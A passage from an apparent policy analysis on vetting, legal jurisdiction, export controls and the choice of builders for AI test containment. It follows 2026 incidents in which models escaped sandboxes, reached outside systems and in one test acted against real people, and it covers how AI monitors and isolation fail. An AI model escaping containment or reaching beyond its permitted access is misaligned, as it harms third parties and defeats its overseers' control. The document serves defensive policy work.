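| Who needs approval | Anyone able to get the weights or an unguarded model | Anyone able to change, monitor or stop the test environment |
| Who decides | The government, after an FBI check | The developer, under a regulator's rules |
| What happens afterwards | Renewal every three years; for the riskiest access, reports by colleagues | Observation by supervisors, random tests, limits on hours |
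| Role it suits better | Inspection | Containment |
| Main weakness | Ignores builders who never touch the model | The developer has a commercial interest in approving people quickly |

Just Security recommends matching the checks on people to the access they have. Most employees would have only their immigration status and name checked. Those who query unreleased models or run dangerous tests would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something like a clearance investigation. This is sensible for inspectors, but the scheme has no level for engineers who control only the network, and they would probably end up in the lowest one.

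### How well vetting works

Nobody knows how many betrayals vetting prevents. The select-agent programme has unusually good public records, but they are hard to interpret. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people ineligible, or about 0.6%. In 2024 it found 18, and the most common reason was unlawful presence in the United States. The low rate might mean that dangerous people rarely apply, that the rule deters them or that the check misses them.

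The programme also reports that, since it began in 2003, work with these agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. Vetting alone doesn't explain this record, because the same laboratories must also follow strict safety rules and undergo inspections.

Vetting's failures are better known than its successes. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guard member, held the same clearance when he posted intelligence reports in an online chat group. His superiors had already caught him looking at material he didn't need for his job, but they let him keep his access.

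Vetting may have failed more seriously in biology. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, he kept working with dangerous germs for years after 2003, when the FBI began its own checks on people who handle them.

These cases show that an initial check, even one that reveals debts and false answers, can't reveal a resentment that the person will develop three years later. Teixeira's case suggests that even good evidence that emerges later is wasted if nobody acts on it. The cases don't prove that vetting is useless, because millions of people have held clearances and only a few are known to have betrayed that trust.

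Better screening helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 applicants would leak a model's weights if they could. A check that catches half of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would miss five potential leakers and flag about 200 people who wouldn't leak.

| | Would leak | Wouldn't leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 200 | 205 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,790 | 9,795 |
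| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The developer has halved its risk, which may be well worth the money. But about 98% of the people it turned away were innocent, and five leakers passed the check and now work there as trusted staff. A stricter check might catch two or three more leakers but reject several hundred more innocent people.

It's often better to limit what a trusted person can do alone. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began to require two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers. It also monitored staff for unusual activity and had independent auditors check for rule violations. Under a two-person rule, each of the five leakers would have needed a dishonest or inattentive colleague.

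The rule also helps catch honest mistakes, which makes it one of the few security measures that suit both roles. A second engineer who had to test every network route before a run might notice an open connection that the first had missed. Government vetting, by contrast, looks mainly for threats such as terrorism and espionage, and Mitch and colleagues caution that it might miss people who are negligent or tempted by money.

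A distinguished background in security isn't enough either. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, co-wrote the Nevo-led RAND report on protecting model weights. His firm plainly had people who understood how attackers steal them, but its test machines were connected to the internet.

### What it costs to exclude foreigners

Clearances exclude many of the people who know most about AI. Just Security cites a July 2023 figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also cites a survey of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, in which 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

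These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because some researchers born abroad have become US citizens and some of those educated abroad are Americans. Naturalized citizens can get clearances, though close relatives in China would make the investigation longer and the outcome less certain. The figures also describe researchers, so they would matter a great deal for inspection, where a developer may want one of the few people who understand a particular technique. Building an isolated network takes more ordinary skills, which many American citizens have.

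The US excludes non-citizens from nearly all classified information. They can't hold a clearance, but can sometimes get a limited access authorization. The sponsor has to show that the person has rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs, and that no suitable cleared citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the government could release to the person's own country, which would rule out almost everything for a Chinese citizen.

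Excluding foreigners could weaken security. A developer that loses a third of its candidates may hire someone less able, and in containment an honest but mediocre engineer is a more familiar danger than a spy. Researchers who feel unwelcome may also take their knowledge to China, which actively recruits them. But hiring foreigners carries a risk too, because a foreign government can threaten a researcher's family at home. The select-agent rule, which bars nationals of a few countries and requires individual investigation of everyone else, seems a fair compromise for inspectors.

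### Making sure the vetting happens

A developer can write good vetting rules into a contract without ever finding out whether the contractor followed them. Mitch and colleagues studied how US regulators and industries have handled this problem in areas including chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the power grid, classified contracting, health records and payment cards.

They concluded that a working system needs four things: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, independent checks, and penalties or rewards that matter. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied. The power industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't follow them fully until Congress made enforcement possible in 2005. The overseers of health records lost 30% of their investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches rose sharply. Cybersecurity rules for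 chemical plants went more than a decade without an update, and the whole programme lapsed in 2023.

The clearest lesson is that self-certification is unreliable. The Pentagon used to let contractors attest that they were protecting sensitive unclassified data. In 2019, auditors visited a sample of these contractors and found that they hadn't consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked even multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. The health department found similar problems when it began auditing hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves.

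Outside checks can also fail. Some scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards didn't reliably detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws got certificates. Detailed rules are easy to check but encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. Flexible rules fit more situations, but they require assessors who can tell a good security plan from a bad one, and few people yet have the experience to do that for AI test environments.

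Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which system produces the best security, because there is little public data on results. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. But the finding about self-certification fits the poor screening by Anthropic's vendors. A developer that requires vetting should ask to see the records for a random sample of the contractor's staff before the work starts.

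## Which country's law applies, and who is excluded by nationality

The laws that apply to a contractor depend on where it is incorporated, where its staff work and what citizenship they hold. A developer needs to find out which country's courts can hold the contractor to account after a failure, which country's government can compel it to hand over what it holds, and which country's export rules limit what the developer may show it. These can be different countries, even for a single contractor.

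### Courts, compulsion and export rules

The table assumes that the developer is American.

| | US firm with only American staff | Firm with staff in the US and Israel | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose courts can hold it to account? | American courts | American courts for the US entity, and for the Israeli one if it has agreed to them; otherwise mainly Israeli courts | British courts; American courts only in narrow cases |
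| Whose government can compel it to hand things over? | The US government | Both governments | The British government, which already has them |
| Whose export rules limit what it may see? | None, since nothing leaves the country or reaches a foreigner | US rules, for anything that goes to Tel Aviv or to foreign staff | US rules, because London is abroad |

If an American contractor's test environment lets a model damage another American company, the victim can sue in a US court. If the contractor loses and doesn't pay, the court can seize its money. If the contractor is split between two countries, the outcome depends on which legal entity signed the contract and which one has the money. A US subsidiary with almost no money is easy to sue, but the winner may have to pursue the parent company abroad to get paid.

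A developer can protect itself by having the contractor's parent company sign the contract too, and by agreeing to settle disputes through arbitration. Courts in most countries, including Israel and Britain, enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty. Third parties whose systems a model attacks haven't signed the contract, so these terms don't help them. They would benefit more if the developer required the contractor to carry insurance for that damage.

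Suing a foreign government is harder still. American law generally makes foreign states immune from lawsuits, with an exception for some damage that occurs in the United States. But in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a Maryland man who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrongdoing had taken place abroad. An American whose systems were damaged by one of UK AISI's tests would probably face the same obstacle and have to sue in Britain.

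Governments can usually compel people and companies on their own territory to hand over information, and American court orders can also cover documents that a US company controls abroad. The US and Israeli governments may therefore both be able to demand the same test results from a firm with offices in New York and Tel Aviv. A confidentiality clause doesn't override a lawful order, though it can require the firm to tell the developer about the order when the law allows. UK AISI is part of the British government, so the government doesn't need to compel it to hand over anything.

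Export rules apply before the work begins. Israel's rules cover some hacking tools, so an Israeli contractor might need its government's permission to send an exercise to an American client. The American rules matter more here because they can apply even if nothing crosses a border.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Foreign persons include organizations incorporated abroad and anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, apart from a few protected groups such as refugees.

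Suppose a developer gives controlled source code to an Indian citizen who works in its San Francisco office on a temporary visa. Under US law, the developer has exported the code to India. If the employee had a green card, there would be no export. If the employee had been born in Iran but had later become a British citizen, the export would be to Britain.

A deemed export needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the foreign national's country would need one. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Under the ordinary rules, a developer can therefore probably show weights to a British citizen without a licence.

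The developer must also have released the technology. Commerce explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights probably is a release, since the weights are the technology. Querying a model doesn't reveal its weights or source code, so ordinary use probably isn't a release. Commerce took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

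Inspectors who work inside a company are more likely to trigger the rule than those who only send queries. A release can be spoken as well as written, so an engineer who explains a controlled training method to a foreign inspector in an interview may have exported it.

Commerce could still argue that queries are a release, because a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreign person in the United States isn't a deemed export. This reply seems right for an inspector who sends a model some test questions, but less convincing for a foreign AI company that sends millions of queries to copy the model.

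### The directive of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. A small group of partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

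At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's account of the letter, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for "an individually-validated license" before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

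The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for an item that might otherwise reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

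Commerce often sends such "is informed" letters, but usually about narrower risks. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* cites letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China. It isn't obvious why a provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence would require a licence for a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. It also points to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce doesn't have that power yet.

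Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to.

Access returned in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Selected partners |
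| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | US organizations on a government list |
| July 1 | The public | The listed US organizations, with talks about adding others |

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with the organizations listed in an annex. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes his reason, that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organizations. Their access now depended on their employer rather than their nationality.

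Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal came a week after Legion sued and left unresolved whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but if it is correct, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to protect anyone from that attack. The case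 for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger because that model had fewer safeguards.

### Whether allied governments may test American models

In August 2026, the US administration finished a voluntary framework, under Executive Order 14409, for reviewing the most capable models before release. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government had no plans to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know whether the framework limits sharing models with foreign governments. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, still listed this as unanswered.

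*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the order as giving the US government an exclusive preview before any other trusted partner. On that reading, allied institutes would get access later but would not be excluded.

Officials' behaviour in September fits that reading. Kelly (2026), relying on Politico's reporting, writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked the two companies not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy hadn't prevented UK AISI from helping to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June release. American agencies may have tested that model first too, or the policy may have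 been newer than the official implied.

The administration reversed the request in October. Developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report summarized by Reuters in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI had gone 17 days without early access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It isn't clear whether American agencies still get access first.

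The request wasn't an export control, so the companies could presumably have refused it. But they had seen in June how quickly Commerce could impose one. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that because of this threat, the framework is not truly voluntary, even though the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The think tank criticizes the administration, but HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, also doubts how voluntary the reviews are.

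Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models either, and that giving it this power would take legislation. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American developer might then face a British demand for access and an American order forbidding it. For now, UK AISI depends on the developers' goodwill and on the US government not objecting.

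The 17 days set UK AISI back less than they might have. OpenAI and Anthropic had already released the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, so UK AISI's staff could presumably use them as ordinary customers. They lacked time with the models before the release, when a developer can still fix what a tester finds.

On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The offer to other countries would be much less useful if UK AISI saw new models only after the public did.

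### The dispute over nationality limits

The best reason for keeping foreigners out, at least for a while, is that a model good at finding software flaws can find them in the systems of American banks, hospitals and government agencies. Any foreign government that tests the model before the owners have fixed those flaws could learn of them and keep them for its own use. The official who spoke to Axios in June said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. In September the White House gave a similar reason for making UK AISI wait, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle.

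Officials can also impose a limit based on nationality quickly, because they don't have to investigate thousands of people, decide which foreign companies to trust, or wait for Congress.

The allies reply that they also have banks and hospitals to protect. Several were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems when the directive cut them off. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union got an offer of access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. It argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. Attackers can get into American systems through an unrepaired flaw in a European supplier's software, so allied defenders' work also protects Americans.

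The United States doesn't accept such dependence for itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a presidential memorandum had told agencies a week earlier to make sure no company could cut them off from AI systems they rely on. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, making the same point about the American models: "It is never a good idea to have one option".

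After Edward Snowden's leaks became public in 2013, Barack Obama tried to reassure Americans by explaining that one of the surveillance programmes did not apply to US citizens. This alarmed people in other countries and led European customers to look for alternatives to American technology. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Cameron Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary at the time of the leaks, expects the directive to have a similar effect, and counts about 46 countries that already put public money into their own AI projects. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. Allies may depend on American models for years, even if they resent it.

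A delay of a few weeks for a model with exceptional hacking ability is easy to defend, provided the government uses the time to fix things and then gives allies access. The June directive was much cruder, putting British safety testers, Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's own engineers under the same restriction as Russian military intelligence. UK AISI's accident in July gives American officials a better reason for caution, since its staff let Mythos 5 act against real people online. But officials should respond by asking about UK AISI's network controls, and they should ask the same questions of an American tester with the same controls.

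### What jurisdiction changes for builders and inspectors

For a containment contract, jurisdiction mainly determines who pays for a failure and who can order the builder to change its methods. An American regulator can't inspect or shut down a network in Tel Aviv on its own authority, and an American victim may struggle to collect damages from a builder there. The developer should therefore accept liability to third parties itself, or hire a builder with enough insurance or property in the United States to pay them.

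Export rules affect people who monitor a model more than they affect builders, because monitoring involves reading what the model writes, while many builders never handle the model. Under the broad reading that Commerce adopted in June, Irregular's Israeli staff would have needed a licence to test Mythos 5 or read its transcripts.

The directive could also have removed foreign employees who monitored Anthropic's own tests or had authority to stop them. Anthropic hasn't said whether this happened. A developer can prepare for a similar order, even one that arrives late on a Friday afternoon, by making sure every test has someone on duty who could still monitor the model and stop it.

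The right to sue protects a developer less when the other party is an inspector, because no court can undo the disclosure of a secret to a foreign government. The developer needs to know who else may learn what the inspector learns. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information about the risks and abilities of advanced models and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). A finding that a developer shares with UK AISI might therefore reach the Canadian government. That may be desirable if the finding is a warning about a dangerous ability, but not if it includes a working method for getting past the model's safeguards.

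Before giving an institute access, a developer should agree with it in writing on which agencies and countries may see the results, and whether they may see the method as well as the conclusion. The developer can also limit what the institute is able to pass on by keeping the weights on its own servers.

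## Choosing who builds and runs the containment

A developer can know who owns a contractor, who works there and which courts it answers to, and still not know whether the contractor's machines will contain a model. Instead of hiring a contractor, the developer could build the containment environment itself, rent one from a cloud provider or ask a government laboratory to run the test.

### The four candidates

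The developer is in the best position to stop a model. In most tests the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off its output even after the test machines have failed. The developer also has more engineers to spare than anyone else. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched its recent in-house tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's standard containment software. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

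A developer's main weakness is that it wants to finish the test and release the model. Its own network is also close to the test environment. In July, OpenAI's environment failed and its models got into the company's internal systems, even though OpenAI had plenty of money and skilled staff.

An evaluation contractor has experience and can offer a wide variety of tests. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on several models before a release, according to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. Few developers could invent that many realistic exercises themselves. But when a developer uses a contractor, each company may assume that the other has checked a setting, as seems to have happened with Irregular's open connection. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names aren't already in use, but in one exercise it missed a little-known website.

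Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep millions of customers' systems separate, even when some customers attack others. Amazon and Microsoft also run data centres with no internet connection for classified US government work. All three could afford to compensate victims. However, the customer usually decides which connections are open, so a provider would probably have supplied Irregular's faulty setup as ordered. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured on Amazon's cloud. The three companies also build their own AI models, which might deter a rival from using their services. No known case from 2026 shows how well a cloud provider would do the whole job of containment.

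A government laboratory has no products to release or clients to please, and it can call on its country's security agencies. UK AISI stopped its faulty test within about an hour of the first alert. But a laboratory whose job is to find out what models can do may give them too much freedom. In its incident report, AISI describes its test conditions as "deliberately permissive". Government laboratories are also hard to sue, and they couldn't take over all the testing that developers now buy.

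For most hacking tests, it is probably best for the contractor to design the exercise and the developer to run it on its own machines, after somebody else has tested the isolation. The developer would still get the contractor's ideas, and one company would be responsible for the network. A cloud provider could supply the disconnected machines. A government laboratory is the natural choice when a test needs classified information. This judgement is based on only a handful of cases. A contractor that meets the requirements below is a better choice than a developer that doesn't.

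### What to require of a builder

The requirements in this table apply to all four candidates and are listed roughly in the order someone would check them. A security clearance wouldn't satisfy any of them.

| Requirement | When to check it | What a clearance would add |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of competence | Before choosing the builder | Nothing about technical skill |
| Acceptance test by someone other than the builder | Before the first run and after every change | Nothing |
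| Monitoring during runs | Before the first run, then throughout | Some assurance that those reading secret transcripts won't leak them |
| A named person who can halt a run | Before each run, with a drill | Nothing |
| Deadlines for telling all clients about incidents | When signing the contract | A duty to report to the government, but not to other clients |
| Liability | When signing the contract | Nothing |
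| A limit on reliance on one supplier | When signing, then every year | A disadvantage, because fewer firms would qualify |

A builder can show competence by writing down, for the particular test, how a model could misuse each tool, permission and network route. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's guidance of November 2026, recommends this exercise, called threat modelling, as one of its main actions. Asking the builder's engineers to find faults hidden in a practice network would test their skill directly. A list of impressive clients is weaker evidence of competence, since Irregular had one.

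The acceptance test should start with someone trying to reach an outside address from every machine. Anthropic advises outside testers to go further and have the model itself look for weaknesses in the configuration, then try to escape. The model does this under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish the task.

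Anthropic asks the testing organization to do all this, so a contractor could end up checking its own work. A separate security firm or the developer's own security team would be better. Johnson reports that in their October guidance, US agencies encouraged AI companies to let "independent, external auditors" assess their controls and monitoring.

Watching some trial runs for problems isn't enough. Even if 1 run in 10,000 had an incident, which is above the rate Irregular reported, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would need to watch about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Testing the connection directly would reveal an open route in a single attempt.

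The builder also can't rely on an old test result, because a new model may escape an environment that held an earlier one. Someone should repeat the test for each new model. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to be sealed off from the real ones they run on). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists new paths to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate.

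Monitoring has to happen while the test is running, and it shouldn't depend entirely on AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models, because there was too much data for people to read. Such monitors often read a model's written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, warns that several of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. A simple alarm that goes off whenever a machine contacts an unapproved address works regardless of what the model writes. UK AISI discovered its own incident because of unusual network traffic.

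Someone on duty must be able to stop the run without asking permission, and the contract should name that person. If a contractor runs the machines, each company needs such a person, because the contractor can disconnect the machines and the developer can cut off the model. The Australian government recommends practising emergency shutdowns and giving models short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. The US agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarting, but an engineer who sees a model attacking a third party shouldn't have to reach an executive before stopping it.

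The contract could require the builder to warn every client that uses the same environment within a day of suspecting a fault. Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI, so one day is demanding but possible. The first warning needs to describe only the fault, without naming the client whose test revealed it, and no client should be able to veto it. The contract matters because the law leaves much of this open. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

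The developer and the builder can divide liability by cause. The builder would pay if the machines differed from the agreed setup, and the developer would pay if it had approved an unsafe setup. This works only if both have signed a written description of the setup. Victims shouldn't have to wait for the companies to settle their dispute, so the developer should compensate them first and then recover what it can from the builder.

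A developer can limit its own reliance on a supplier, but it can't control how many of its rivals use the same one. It should at least keep the right to run the supplier's exercises elsewhere, and keep a second environment ready. Anthropic benefited from having its own environments in the summer of 2026, when it paused external hacking tests of unreleased models but needed only a brief pause for its internal tests. Only a regulator or an industry body could ask each developer which supplier it used and find out that four of them depended on the same firm.

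### What organizations changed after the summer

Anthropic's measures of August 31 are the most important for contractors. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent months strengthening its security before the incidents, but that work had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

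For its own tests, Anthropic built a program that detects when a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation.

It asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test machines should have no connection except to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the environment. The tester should verify this before every evaluation and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. The tester should also instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no connection. Anthropic thinks the false claim in Irregular's environments may have led Claude to doubt that the systems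 it found were real.

These practices would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests with them in place and says it follows them itself. But its announcement doesn't describe any audit of whether testers comply, and written commitments are of little use unless somebody checks them, as with the Pentagon's contractors.

Irregular disabled the exercise that it blamed for the incidents and expanded its manual review of what models do. It also plans to keep clearer records of each test's setup, publish a paper on good practice, and check repeatedly that fictional names haven't become real websites. The repeated checks are sensible because someone could register a fictional name after the exercise is written. Irregular is setting up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, but the team will consist of its own staff, so a client should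 still insist on an outside test.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring, and re-examine how it designs evaluations and their environments. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped with the work. The changes apply to the institute's own tests, but Anthropic's practices should also cover UK AISI whenever it tests Anthropic's unreleased models with the cyber safeguards reduced.

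OpenAI needed more than one attempt to contain its models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes how the company announced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring in August, after internal tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. A research model still gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

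During the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for itself and other developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The eventual aim is full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

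"Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI's November 18 account, describes frontier training with no live internet access and containment that the company's strongest models continually test. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An automatic stop is a good response to the June incident, in which on-call staff looked at an alert and let the run continue.

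These OpenAI measures are for environments that the company runs itself. They wouldn't have prevented its model's attack from Irregular's environment, because they don't seal a contractor's network.

### What governments might require

Containment guidance from governments is still mostly voluntary. The US and Australian documents are recommendations, as are the Canadian guidelines on restricting AI agents' access that Kervin (2026) describes in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*. Britain plans to develop good practice with the industry, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures in August,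 and that lawmakers criticized its strategy as ad hoc. Contractors can't build to those measures unless they have seen them.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published one of the main calls for the US government to do more. Its commentary on the Hugging Face breach, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), blames both the developers' security and the rules that govern AI. According to a summary from a Mexican university (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *Out of Bounds*), the commentary demands enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger requirements to evaluate models. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also wants mandatory reporting, along with the power to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use models internally.

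The case for mandatory reporting is the strongest. Google's incident stayed out of public view for weeks, and existing laws did little to reveal such cases. California has a reporting law, but officials there said the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A threshold that excludes a break-in at another company's servers seems too high. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. A new law should also require whoever ran the environment to report, because a contractor may learn of a fault before some of its clients do.

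Containment standards are harder to write, but they can build on existing ones. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented the testing failures, and that Congress could set up a reporting system. The first claim is convincing for Irregular's open connection but less so for OpenAI's July breach, which involved unknown software flaws. Even in that case, an ordinary incident procedure should have caught the earlier warnings.

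The main objection to heavy requirements is that they could leave few organizations able to test models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says OpenAI's monitoring needs 20% extra computing during development, and expects this to make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. Testing could also become harder for small firms, which might not be able to afford round-the-clock monitoring or insurance against a model's attacks. UK AISI needed about two months and a national security agency's help to make its changes. If small testers gave up, developers would do even more of their own testing, and the remaining contractors would each serve more clients.

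Strict rules can also make tests less realistic, so a model looks less dangerous than it is. A builder can put copies of useful websites and software inside the environment, but these won't include everything an attacker would find.

The objection is a good reason to limit the rules to dangerous tests. A tester that only sends a model written questions doesn't need a sealed network. The Australian government aims its guidance at higher-risk tests, such as those in which a model can run code or use networks, or has had its safeguards reduced. Some requirements also cost very little, such as trying to connect to an outside address, naming someone who can stop the run and promising to warn other clients. These steps address much of what went wrong in 2026. Insurance and constant monitoring cost far more, but a small contractor could avoid some of that expense by running its exercises on a developer's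 machines.

Some organizations still couldn't meet even the cheap requirements. They shouldn't connect a model to their own networks while its safeguards are off, but they can write exercises for someone else to run.

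## Choosing who inspects, and with how much access

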